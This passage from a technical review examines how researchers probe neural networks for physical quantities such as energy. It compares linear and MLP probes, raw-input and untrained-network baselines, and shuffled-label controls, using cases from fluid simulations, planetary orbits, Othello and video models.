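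On the supernova, all the architectures predicted the next state poorly, and no linear probe reached a correlation much above 0.2. The average error in energy fell as the method became more flexible, from 140% with the linear probe to 126% with the MLP probe, 65% after retraining the network's last layer, and 18% after fine-tuning all its weights on the energy task. Fine-tuning also raised the correlation to 0.71. Seen alone, the fine-tuning result would wrongly suggest that the original network represented supernova energy well.

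Internò and colleagues conclude that the network learned the answer during fine-tuning, and the steady fall in error supports this. But the network's poor forecasts don't imply that its layers had lost information about the physical state. Its inputs include density, pressure and temperature, and the simulation obtains internal energy from a lookup table of such properties. The network could learn that table during fine-tuning without a model of how supernovae evolve.

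### A raw-input baseline needs the same structure as the probe

The gap between 0.83 and 0.32 in the turbulent layer looks like strong evidence that the network did something useful. It looks much weaker once one writes down the target. For this gas, internal energy is

E = 1.5 × (pressure summed over all cells × the size of a cell)

Pressure is one of the four input channels, alongside density and two components of velocity, so the current energy is an exactly linear function of the raw input. The probe's target is the energy one step later, which should be close to the current energy if the gas cools only a little in each step. Yet the linear probe on raw inputs had an average error of 58.5%.

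Internò and colleagues probed the activations by applying the same small linear map to every cell and adding up the results. For the raw inputs, they flattened the whole grid into one long vector and ran a linear regression. At 128 by 128 cells with four channels, that regression has 65,536 weights, and it has to learn from data to weight every pressure cell equally and set all the other weights to zero. The activation probe treats all cells equally by design.

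They had nine simulations to train the probes on. Suppose that each supplied 100 snapshots, for 900 examples. If all 65,536 inputs varied independently and by the same amount, a least-squares fit with the smallest possible weights would have an expected R² on new data of

900 / 65,536 ≈ 0.014

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. The fit would do this badly even though a perfect linear formula exists and the data contain no noise. Real pressure fields are smoother, and neighbouring cells carry similar values, so a somewhat higher correlation such as 0.32 is what one would expect.

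A matched baseline would apply one linear map, with four weights and a constant to fit, to the four channels of each cell and then sum the results. The weights 0, 0, 0 and 1.5, multiplied by the size of a cell, give the current energy exactly. Unless the energy changes a lot in one step, this baseline should beat the probe on the activations. The formula that symbolic regression extracted from the activation probe, E ≈ 1.48P, is also consistent with the probe computing energy from the pressure, which the network needed to keep anyway to predict the next state.

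The same problem is worse for the red supergiant. Even on a grid of 64 cells a side, the regression on flattened raw inputs has 1.3 million weights, and the probes had only three training simulations. A regression this large would have failed on so little data even if the target were plain pressure. Internò and colleagues nonetheless describe the nearly fivefold reduction in error from raw inputs to activations as "proving high-level abstraction".

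Their formula for the supergiant, E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv_r², where ρ is density and v_r is radial velocity, has a similar weakness. They interpret the second term, which has the right units, as a correction for the kinetic energy of convection. But internal energy by definition excludes the energy of the gas's bulk motion. The term more likely reflects a probe error or a correlation in the data than a law the network discovered.

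A raw-input baseline needs the same form as the activation probe. If one probe shares weights between cells, sums over space or takes in several time steps, the other should too, and both should get the same training examples and equal tuning. If the baseline then does worse, the difference can only come from what the activations contain. These fluid experiments had no matched baseline, so they don't show whether the networks computed any part of the energy or only passed on the pressure.

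### Two opposite conclusions from planetary orbits

The orbit experiment is a better test because force is not a linear function of the inputs. The network receives positions, and Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The form of the regression alone therefore cannot explain the raw-input score of 0.45.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a transformer of the same size on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted held-out positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics or only a good way to continue orbits, and they deliberately avoided standard probes. They argue that when many different descriptions of the state can be predicted from the same activations, a probe cannot show which one the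 model uses.

Their alternative, the inductive bias probe, tests how a model generalises from little data. They generate many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, fine-tune the model on each, and compare its answers on new inputs. In the simplest version, a model that has learned the state should give the same answer to two inputs in the same state on every task, and often different answers to inputs in different states. For orbits, they used 100 tasks whose answers were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar states.

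They also fine-tuned it to predict force. Its predictions were poor, and symbolic regression produced a different strange law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model with direct access to the true state recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the training data were good enough for a model given the right variables.

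Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that fine-tuning on narrow data had overwritten physics the network had already learned. Their linear probe on the frozen transformer reached a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, while the fully fine-tuned network reached 0.05. Fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers most. Among the most heavily modified neurons, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed about the same. They also found that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, whereas the original training data had covered a wide range.

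Their most informative results compare the probes layer by layer. In the early blocks, the MLP probe recovers force better than the linear probe. The linear probe then catches up, and its correlation peaks at about 0.91 in the tenth block. This is evidence that successive layers of the network perform some of the nonlinear computation, because the same kind of probe, trained on the same data, recovers force more accurately with depth. They chose the tenth block by its performance on the same 50 test sets used for the reported score, which inflates the score slightly. An untrained transformer might show part of the same improvement, but they don't report that comparison.

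Their claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is weaker, because it rests on a term in one of seven candidate formulas. That formula, the one they prefer, contains 0.1/r² but also needs a sine term. The simplest formula they list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), would make gravity stronger for planets further out.

Both groups can be right about what they measured. Force is fairly easy to read out from the frozen transformer, but the same transformer fails to build on Newton's variables when it is trained further. Internò and colleagues have a plausible explanation for that failure, but a high linear score doesn't show whether the model relies on the Newtonian state, which is what Vafa and colleagues asked. A network could continue orbits by fitting Kepler's ellipses, with force appearing in its activations as a by-product.

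### How relabelling the Othello board removed a nonlinear code

Vafa and colleagues support their criticism of standard probes with an example from research on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and probed it for the colour of the piece on each square. Linear probes did poorly and MLP probes did well, which suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then worked well on the same kind of network.

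A little algebra shows how a change of labels can have this effect. Let p be +1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise. Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the piece, with black as +1, is

c = p · t

Suppose that a layer holds p and t as plain numbers, that t is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, and that p is independent of t and also averages zero. Then c is uncorrelated with both p and t, so the best linear probe for colour has an R² of 0. An MLP probe can learn to multiply p by t and reach an R² of 1. The layer only appears to encode colour nonlinearly, because the probe does the multiplication itself to compute a quantity that the network doesn't use.

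A separate linear probe for each turn would have hidden all this. Players in Othello normally alternate, so the move number almost always determines t, and for a fixed t the colour is either p or −p. The time-dependent probe gains its advantage on orbits in the same way.

The same mistake is possible with energy. If a linear probe fails on E, the layer may hold the state, as network A does, or it may hold some other function of the energy. The probe's score depends heavily on which function the layer holds. With energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe for E scores 0.96 on a layer that holds √(2E), the greatest distance the mass will reach from the centre. The same probe scores 0.11 on the dials. Before concluding that a code is nonlinear, a researcher can try other natural targets, such as the amplitude, the logarithm of the energy, or the kinetic and potential parts separately.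 Each extra target gives a probe another chance to succeed by luck, so the raw-input probes should be tested on the same targets.

The relabelling did not settle whether networks like this rely on the board. Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. The models seemed to group positions by their legal moves, which was all their original task had required.

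### Gaps between linear and MLP probes in video and robot models

In recent work on larger models, MLP probes sometimes do better than linear probes, sometimes the same, and sometimes worse. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* compared six video models on two tests of whether a scene is physically plausible. One test, MVP, uses pairs of nearly identical videos with opposite answers. A pair counts only if the probe gets both videos right, so random guessing would score 25%. Linear probes scored between 36% and 50%, and MLP probes between 65% and 88%.

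On the other test, IntPhys2, the advantage mostly disappears. Each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and the probe must rank both possible clips above both impossible ones, which a random ranking does one time in six. The MLP probe did better than the linear probe on three of the six models and worse on the other three. Several of these differences are tiny. The test set has 51 scenes, so the linear probe's lead of 2.6 percentage points on V-JEPA amounts to little more than one scene. The gap is larger on V-JEPA 2, where the MLP probe scored 54% and the linear probe 39%.

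The probes had 5,930 training videos for MVP but only 604 clips for IntPhys2, so the MLP probes may have had too little data on IntPhys2. The results therefore don't establish that these models encode the physics of MVP less linearly than the physics of IntPhys2. A third kind of probe, which uses attention over the whole sequence of activations, reached 95% on MVP with V-JEPA. It had more information as well as more capacity than the linear and MLP probes, which received only an average over space and time.

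For world models that learn from pixels and actions, the gap between linear and MLP probes is often small because the linear probe already does well. *LeWorldModel* describes a 15-million-parameter network that turns each video frame into a short vector and learns to predict the next frame's vector from the current ones and the agent's action. An additional training term keeps the vectors spread out so that the network can't make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same vector. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* reports probe results for this network on several simulated tasks. For the angle of a block that the agent pushes across a table, the correlation is 0.955 with a linear probe and 0.997 with an MLP probe.

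In that paper's most instructive result, both kinds of probe fail to locate the same object. The scene has two balls, one that moves by itself and one that the agent controls. Both probes locate the free ball almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99, but for the controlled ball the correlation is 0.16 with the linear probe and 0.06 with the MLP probe. An identical MLP probe found the free ball in the same vectors, so the failure was not due to a weak probe. The same kind of probe also found the controlled ball, with a correlation above 0.999, in a version of the network that had additional training on object positions. The original network had evidently dropped the controlled ball's position, and it reached the goal in about 1% of trials, compared with 92% for the modified version.

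Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, found that linear probes usually beat MLP probes on OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The probes had to predict how the model's embedding of the scene, its initial encoding of the camera image, would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. The MLP probe did better in six of 48 comparisons, never by a statistically significant margin. Molinari and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model stores such knowledge linearly.

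This result may only show that the MLP probes had too little data, as the paper acknowledges. The activations have 4,096 dimensions and the MLP's hidden layer is twice as wide, so its first layer alone has more than 33 million weights. The training data contained at most about 47,000 time steps, many of them nearly identical to their neighbours.

They also trained both kinds of probe on the embeddings that the model starts from, to test whether a probe could work out the change in the scene without the model's later layers. Probes with access to activations beat this baseline on every task and at every time horizon. These probes had a slight advantage, because some of them received both the activations and the embeddings, and the combined probes account for 12 of the 16 best results. This comparison is close to conditional probing, except that the probes with access to activations had larger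 inputs and more attempts.

### How flexible should the probe be?

Internò and colleagues argue for simple probes because such probes have little capacity to compute a quantity themselves. The supernova example shows that a probe without this restriction can do so. Internò and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear probe will miss a quantity that the network stores in a nonlinear form. The network may still be able to use that quantity, because its later layers are nonlinear and can decode it.

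Pimentel and colleagues had argued for flexible probes, on the grounds that the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate of the information in a representation. *Pareto Probing* (2020), which Pimentel co-wrote, proposed a compromise in which a researcher trains probes at many levels of complexity and records the best score at each. The resulting curve shows how accuracy improves as complexity increases. The area under the curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, is larger when simple probes score well.

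For the spring, we can measure complexity by the number of hidden ReLU units in the probe. Let x and v each be uniform between −1 and 1. With four units, two for x and two for v, a probe can fit each parabola with three equal straight segments, the middle one flat. With eight units it can fit five. The earlier formula for k segments, R² = 1 − 1/k⁴, then puts these scores within reach:

| Hidden units in the probe | Raw input | Network A | Network B |
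|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1 |

Network A matches the raw input at every level, because the probe's first layer can turn x + v and x − v back into x and v without making the probe larger. An MLP probe scores 0.998 on both network A and the raw input, so its score on network A alone does not show that the network computed the energy. Plotting both curves is therefore more informative than reporting one linear and one MLP score, provided that the probes on the raw input have the same form. The method still penalises the network with the dials. That network has already computed the energy, but extracting it would be harder for a small probe than computing it from x and v.

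*Pareto Probing* also found that for simple grammatical tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, word vectors that ignore context could have better curves than BERT's contextual ones. It recommended probing with harder tasks. BERT had a large advantage when the task was to work out the full grammatical structure of a sentence.

The energy of a spring is easy for a probe to compute, since eight hidden units are almost enough. Better targets are quantities that the state determines but a small probe cannot calculate. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, computing the energy takes only a few products and cosines. But the time until the lower arm first flips over depends so intricately on the starting state that a small probe probably couldn't compute it from the positions and velocities. If the same probe could predict that time from a network's activations,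 the network would be more likely than the probe to have done the calculation.

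## Untrained networks and networks trained without the conservation law

A probe can beat guessing the mean on almost any representation of a physical system. An untrained copy of the network is a harder baseline to beat. It has the same layers and input as the trained network, and its random weights usually preserve much of the information about the system's state. If a probe recovers energy equally well from both networks, its score on the trained one is no evidence that the network learned anything about energy.

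An untrained network's random units can raise a linear probe's score for energy, as the four fixed ReLU units did for the spring. The raw-input baseline doesn't measure this contribution, but the probe's score on an untrained copy shows roughly how large it is.

### Untrained networks in research on grammar

Language researchers ran into this problem early. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, worked with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, such as translation and predicting the next word, and added one with random weights. MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units then had to label each word with its part of speech, or with one of 1,327 finer categories called supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. A simple baseline gave each word its most common label.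 These are the percentages of correct labels, using the best LSTM layer:

| Task and probe training data | Most common label | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all data | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1% of data | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 1% of data | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data (about 50,000 sentences), the untrained network came within 3 and 8 points of the best trained one, but with 1% of the data it fell below the simple baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their labels. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the LSTM's activations, and the probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. The random weights had kept the words in a form that was easier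 to recover, and the probe had learned the grammar from its labelled examples.

Reducing the probe's training data separated trained from untrained networks in grammar, because a probe needs many word combinations to learn grammar. It would probably help less with a spring or a pendulum. The energy of a spring is a smooth function of two numbers, which a probe can fit from a modest set of examples.

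### A search for constants in a pendulum model

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Richard Bao compared trained and untrained networks on energy itself. The network was DreamerV3, a world model that updates a recurrent state with each video frame. Bao trained three copies on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum, without physical labels, then froze them.

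Instead of fitting a probe to energy labels, Bao searched the recurrent state for a conserved quantity. The search keeps the 12 directions in which the recurrent state varies most. From those 12 coordinates it forms every product of up to four factors, 1,819 in all, and a candidate C is any weighted sum of these products. Each candidate gets an invariance ratio:

ratio(C) = average variance of C within a motion / total variance of C

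The ratio is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity and near 1 for a quantity that varies as much within one motion as across the whole data set.

For example, if the spring is recorded over complete swings, with energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, position has a ratio of 1, because its average is zero in every motion and all its variance lies within motions. The square of position has a ratio of 2/3, because its average depends on the energy. The ratio for x² + v² is 0.

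Nobody has to try the candidates one at a time. If a is the list of weights, both variances are quadratic in a, and

ratio = aᵀWa / aᵀTa

where W is the average covariance of the products within a motion and T is their total covariance. The smallest ratio occurs at a solution of

Wa = λTa

and λ is the ratio itself. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and standard software returns all its solutions ranked from most to least constant. For a spring with only x² and v² as products, there are two: x² + v² with λ = 0, and x² − v² with λ = 1.

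Constancy alone doesn't identify energy, because E² is also constant. Bao therefore used a second criterion, from Hamiltonian mechanics, to choose among the eight most constant solutions. One fixed matrix B, with Bᵀ = −B, should turn the gradient of C into the system's motion. For the spring, the gradient of E is (x, v) and the motion is (v, −x), so B swaps the two entries and flips one sign. The gradient of E² is 2E times as long, so no single B works at every energy.

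Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction Is Not Physics* that a search for constants can fail badly. They trained an MLP on positions and velocities to output a number that changes little from one time step to the next but differs between motions. For a spring and a pendulum, the squared correlation of this number with energy was below 0.001. It rose above 0.995 once they added a mild penalty based on the true energy at the start of each motion. A flexible network can satisfy the constancy requirement in many ways. For example, cos 8πE is constant during each motion, yet its correlation with E is zero when energies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bao's search reached a correlation of 0.950 by constancy alone and 0.973 with the second criterion, probably because low-degree polynomials can represent fewer such functions.

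The three trained models gave correlations with energy of 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975. The same search on six untrained models gave correlations between 0.170 and 0.908. Bao had carried over a threshold of 0.7 from earlier work on smaller networks, and four of the six untrained models passed it, so by that standard they would count as having learned energy.

Every trained model still beat every untrained one. If training made no difference, the three trained models would take the top three of nine places one time in 84. Bao gives no p-value and calls the separation suggestive. The difference in spread is more striking. The trained models lie within 0.008 of each other, while the untrained ones span a range of 0.74, so a study with only one untrained network could have reported a baseline almost anywhere in that range.

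### Why one pendulum makes this easy

A pendulum has one degree of freedom, its angle. On a plot of angular velocity against angle, each motion follows a curve of constant energy, like the spring's circle, and curves for different energies never cross. A swinging pendulum covers the whole curve for its energy, so anything that stays constant during every swing must be a function of energy. (About 17% of Bao's motions go over the top instead of swinging back, and these also keep a constant direction of rotation.) If a representation keeps the state in a form that the polynomials can handle, the search will find something closely related to energy, however the weights were set. An untrained recurrent network can keep angular velocity because its activations mix the current frame with earlier ones, as in the random reservoirs that Hart and colleagues studied.

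Two separate springs would make a harder test. The energy of each spring is constant, and so is every weighted sum of the two energies, so constancy does not single out the total energy. The second criterion would not single it out either, because B can scale each spring separately.

### Training on a damped pendulum

Bao also trained three models on videos of a pendulum with friction, keeping the architecture, training budget and search the same. With friction, every motion ends at rest in the same place. A continuous quantity that stayed constant along a motion would equal its value at rest throughout. The quantity would therefore have the same value for every motion, so the search should find nothing.

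With too much friction, all motions soon crowd together near the resting point, and many directions look constant for trivial reasons. Bao chose the friction level using only the simulator, before training any damped model, so that the pendulum lost 17% of its energy per period and the motions stayed well apart.

In the damped models, the best candidate's correlation with energy was at most 0.090. Its invariance ratio on held-out data was between 0.983 and 0.994, compared with at most 0.0121 in the frictionless models. The search therefore doesn't produce a constant when the network was trained without a conservation law.

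The result is weaker evidence about what the frictionless models learned. Bao measured constancy while the network received a real frame at every step, so its recurrent state followed the video. Energy falls in the damped videos and stays level in the frictionless ones, so a network that only tracked the pendulum would produce the same contrast without having learned either law. Angle and angular velocity also determine energy in the damped case, so an MLP probe trained on energy labels would probably recover energy from the damped models.

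A sharper test would change the training and keep the test data fixed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this for language in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. They then trained an MLP probe to tell past from present tense and tested it on new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 82.8% on one such network and 82.9% on the same architecture trained on mixed tenses. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced the network's pretrained word vectors with random ones before training, the probe's score fell to about 61%, which shows that most of the information about tense had come from the pretrained vectors.

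Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, ran a similar test on simulated two-dimensional fluids. The main network learned to predict its own later representation of the flow. A second copy learned from made-up dynamics, in which the waves that make up the flow fade and shift at random rates and conserve nothing like energy. A third network never saw time at all and only learned to give shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of one frame similar representations. Modgil then probed all of them on the same held-out real flows. One target was enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid spins and which two-dimensional flow conserves in the absence of viscosity. Another was the number of vortices. The linear probes predicted the logarithms of these targets, with these R² scores:

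| Training | Enstrophy | Number of vortices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.531 |
| Real flow | 0.930 | 0.752 |
| Made-up dynamics | 0.956 | 0.789 |
| Single frames | 0.973 | 0.842 |

The first model's gain over the untrained network can't count as evidence that it learned the laws of the flow, because the other two models do better without having seen fluid physics in motion. Without those two for comparison, the first model would seem to have learned a good deal of fluid physics. The conclusion holds even though, as Modgil notes, the made-up flows change more slowly, which makes them easier to predict, and the single-frame network trained on shifted and rotated copies that the others never saw.

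### Correcting energy drift during prediction

When DreamerV3 predicts without new frames, the constant that Bao found begins to drift. Bao tried pushing the 12 coordinates z back towards the starting value C₀ at every step:

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C(z) / |∇C(z)|²

Setting α = 1 removes the whole drift to a first approximation. Bao tested values up to 0.4. At 0.4, the correction reduced the error in the predicted images over 50 steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three frictionless models. In the damped models, the same correction, using each model's own candidate, increased the error by 0.5%.

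For comparison, Bao held 20 random polynomials constant in each frictionless model. This increased the error by a median of 53.9%. Only seven of the 60 runs reduced the error, all in one model. In that model, the best random polynomial reduced the error by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the recovered constant. Bao has no explanation for this result. The search and the correction used the same 52 videos, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to new videos.

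The random polynomials are a weak comparison because most of them change during real motion, so holding one constant forces the prediction away from the true path. More importantly, the correction can work in a network that never computes energy. Suppose the weights of network A, which stores x + v and x − v, are slightly wrong, so that each predicted step enlarges the spring's circle by 0.1%. After 50 steps the radius is about 5% too large. Moving the state back to its starting circle removes this error, but only the correction computes energy. Bao's result shows that energy drift contributes to the model's prediction error, but not that the model used energy to predict.

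Predictions are often accurate even when their energy drifts. Bukowski and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates each step by removing noise, and applied a correction of the same form. Its pendulum predictions had a mean squared error of only 0.00034, but their energy varied 36,000 times as much within a motion as the simulator's did. The ratio is large mainly because the simulator's energy hardly varies. The standard deviation of the predicted energy within a motion was 0.023, while the energies of different motions span about 14 units.

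### An untrained video transformer in RigidBench

In *RIGIDBENCH*, Jain and Wu (2026) used the untrained control on a much larger model, Wan 2.2, a video generator with a transformer of about five billion parameters. They simulated 5,000 videos of objects falling, rolling and colliding. They then probed the original model, a version fine-tuned on these videos, and a version whose transformer had random weights. The random version kept Wan's trained image encoder, so its transformer received a learned compression of the video.

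For each object and time slot, Jain and Wu averaged the activations over the patches that the object covered. Linear probes and MLP probes with 64 hidden units then predicted the object's position and whether it was touching anything. They scored position by R² and contact by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a touching object above one that isn't touching, where guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over 30 layers and five noise levels:

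| Transformer | Position, linear | Position, MLP | Contact, linear | Contact, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.388 | 0.769 | 0.696 | 0.766 |
| Original Wan 2.2 | 0.709 | 0.878 | 0.799 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.785 | 0.924 | 0.837 | 0.864 |

The original model scores higher than the random one on position by 0.32 with a linear probe, but by only 0.11 with an MLP probe (0.878 against 0.769), because the MLP can decode much of the position information that the random layers pass along. The original model's MLP score is therefore much less impressive than it would be if the random model had scored zero. At one of the five noise levels, the random transformer scores close to the trained ones even with a linear probe. The fine-tuned model's training videos also included the ones used to test the probes, which is a reason for caution about its scores.

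Jain and Wu repeated every fit with shuffled training labels. The scores stayed between −0.011 and −0.003 for position and between 0.489 and 0.515 for contact, for both the random and the trained transformers. So a probe can pass the shuffled-label test on an untrained network.

Some of the random transformer's score may come from how the researchers chose the patches. They used the object's true outline, so any trace of location in a patch helps reveal the answer. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested for this kind of leak in three other video models. They averaged patches from a region on the other side of the frame that mirrored the object's motion. Probes on this region still partly recovered directions of motion, though they did much better on the object itself.

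Kneifl and colleagues used the models' noisy input as their main baseline. At the highest noise level, linear probes on the input were no better than chance, while probes on the activations recovered the speed and direction of a rolling ball. The transformers had therefore made this information much easier to read. Random layers also combine patches and frames, so probing an untrained copy would show how much of the improvement requires learning.

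Jain and Wu also checked that Wan depends on position by removing position information from the activations. They fitted a linear regression for position, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until a new regression explained less than 5% of the variance in position. On average, this removed 34 of 3,072 directions. Wan's error at its training task then rose by 0.602. Deleting the same number of random directions raised the error by 0.012, and removing an equal amount of variance from the activations' main directions raised it by 0.023.

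This is good evidence that Wan uses those directions, though they may also carry other things that vary with position, such as an object's apparent size. It has little bearing on energy, because the probes hardly recovered velocity from the original model, with an average R² of −0.01 even for the MLP. An MLP probe would therefore have had little chance of computing kinetic energy from the same activations.

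### When training only makes the state cleaner

A trained network can beat its untrained copy on energy just by storing position and velocity more accurately. Let the spring's x and v be independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and suppose that a layer holds each of them with some independent Gaussian noise. If the best probes recover x with an R² of p and v with an R² of q, then the best possible probe for energy has

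R² = (p² + q²) / 2

The squares arise because squaring two normal variables with mean zero also squares the correlation between them.

If an untrained video network encodes position well and velocity badly, with p = 0.95 and q = 0.40, the energy score is 0.53. If training to predict the next frame then raises p to 0.99 and q to 0.95, the energy score rises to 0.94. This gain can occur without the network calculating energy anywhere. The same effect may explain the higher and more consistent correlations in Bao's trained models, since they must estimate angular velocity from several frames to make predictions.

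Researchers can check for this by probing both networks for position and velocity as well as energy. If the energy score improves only as much as the cleaner state implies, a learned energy isn't needed to explain the improvement. A linear probe is a better test here, because in this example it scores 0 when predicting energy from x and v alone, however cleanly the layer stores them. If it does better on the trained network, training must have changed the nonlinear features of the state. Modgil's fluid models show that training on the wrong dynamics can also change these features.

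A trained network can also fail to beat its untrained copy for reasons unrelated to what it learned. Modgil looked for weighted sums of activations that vary little within a motion, much like Bao's search with polynomials of degree one. In the untrained network, the best sum had a correlation of 0.948 with energy, because the input consists of velocities and the energy is half their mean square. In the network trained on real flow, the correlation was 0.794. Modgil's criterion required the untrained network to score below 0.8, so no trained network could have passed it for energy.

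## Arbitrary and shuffled labels as controls

In a control task, the researcher gives the probe the same activations but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that the network is unlikely to have learned. If the probe still does well, it can learn a task by itself, and its score on the real labels is weaker evidence about the network. Raw-input and untrained-network baselines instead keep the target the same and change the probe's input.

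### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang designed their main control task to accompany part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe sorts each word of a sentence into one of 45 categories, such as plural noun. They gave each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. For example, "dog" might be labelled 17 in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label, so it has to guess for words that are missing from its training data.

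The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task is its selectivity. These are the percentages for probes on the first contextual layer of the language model ELMo, trained on about 40,000 sentences:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
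| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real labels. The large MLP's score on the random labels shows that it can memorise nearly the whole vocabulary, so memorisation could account for much of its score on the real labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered that score by a tenth of a percentage point and made the probe far more selective. Training on fewer sentences and using weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

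A probe with low selectivity can still be the better choice. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP scored 92.3%, compared with 93.0% on a control with arbitrary rules, such as always choosing the first word of the sentence. The simplest probe was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that a researcher might prefer an MLP here, because a simple probe seems unable to extract some of the information.

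Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table is the best possible solver of a control task, so a researcher who maximises selectivity is choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memory, since knowing a language includes knowing its words. Energy poses a different problem, because a probe can compute it from position and velocity without memorising anything.

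### Shuffled energies

A control task for words gives each word a fixed random label and depends on words recurring. A simulator almost never repeats an exact position and velocity, so the usual substitute is to shuffle the true energies among the training examples, fit the probe to them, and score it on held-out examples. Liao and Cao, for instance, refit their energy direction on shuffled labels to check their intervention.

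Shuffled energies have no relation to the states, so no probe can learn anything from them that carries over to new examples. The best it can do is predict the mean, for an R² of 0. Real probes fall slightly short, because they fit chance patterns. For a linear probe with p weights and n training examples, where n is much larger than p and the inputs vary independently, the expected score is about

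R² ≈ −p/n

With 100 weights and 10,000 examples this is −0.01, about the size of the shuffled-label scores that Jain and Wu found for position.

Memorising therefore raises a probe's selectivity here, whereas it lowers selectivity on words. A probe that gives each new state the label of the nearest training state has an expected R² of −1 on shuffled energies, because its predictions vary as much as the true values and are unrelated to them. On the real energies it might score 0.99, so its selectivity would be 1.99, higher than that of a perfect probe that ignores chance patterns.

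The control also fails to detect when a probe computes the quantity itself. The MLP probe with eight hidden units reaches an R² of 0.998 for the spring's energy on the raw state. It scores about 0 on shuffled energies, so its selectivity is about 0.998. The probe passes because x² + v² is a simple rule and shuffled energies follow no rule.

Bringing back repetition doesn't solve this. Suppose a researcher divides the possible states into a 10 by 10 grid and gives each cell a fixed random energy. An MLP with thousands of units could learn this table, but the one with eight hidden units has only 33 parameters and can't reproduce 100 unrelated values. It would again look selective, even though it computes the real energy almost perfectly.

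Shuffling labels in the right way can still reveal faults in an experiment. For example, if moments of the same frictionless motion appear in both the training set and the test set, a probe can identify the motion and output the energy it memorised. Shuffling labels among individual moments hides this fault, because moments of the same motion then receive different labels. Assigning a single random energy to each whole motion exposes it, because a probe that identifies motions will score well above 0.

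Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, similarly designed their controls to test for a suspected shortcut. They took activations from language models reasoning step by step and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer at once. Their linear probes predicted which activations would lead to a correct answer. Activations from early positions in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than those from late positions, so a probe might have relied only on position. In one control, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.836 on the real labels and 0.552 on the shuffled ones, so position explained little of the result.

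A probe could take a similar shortcut with a damped pendulum, because the pendulum's energy falls with time. Shuffling energies only among states recorded at the same time after release would show how well a probe can predict energy from elapsed time alone.

### Errors measured against a shuffled control

Some studies divide by the control's error instead of subtracting its score. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from language models' representations. They shuffled the targets ten times, averaged the control errors and reported

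error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

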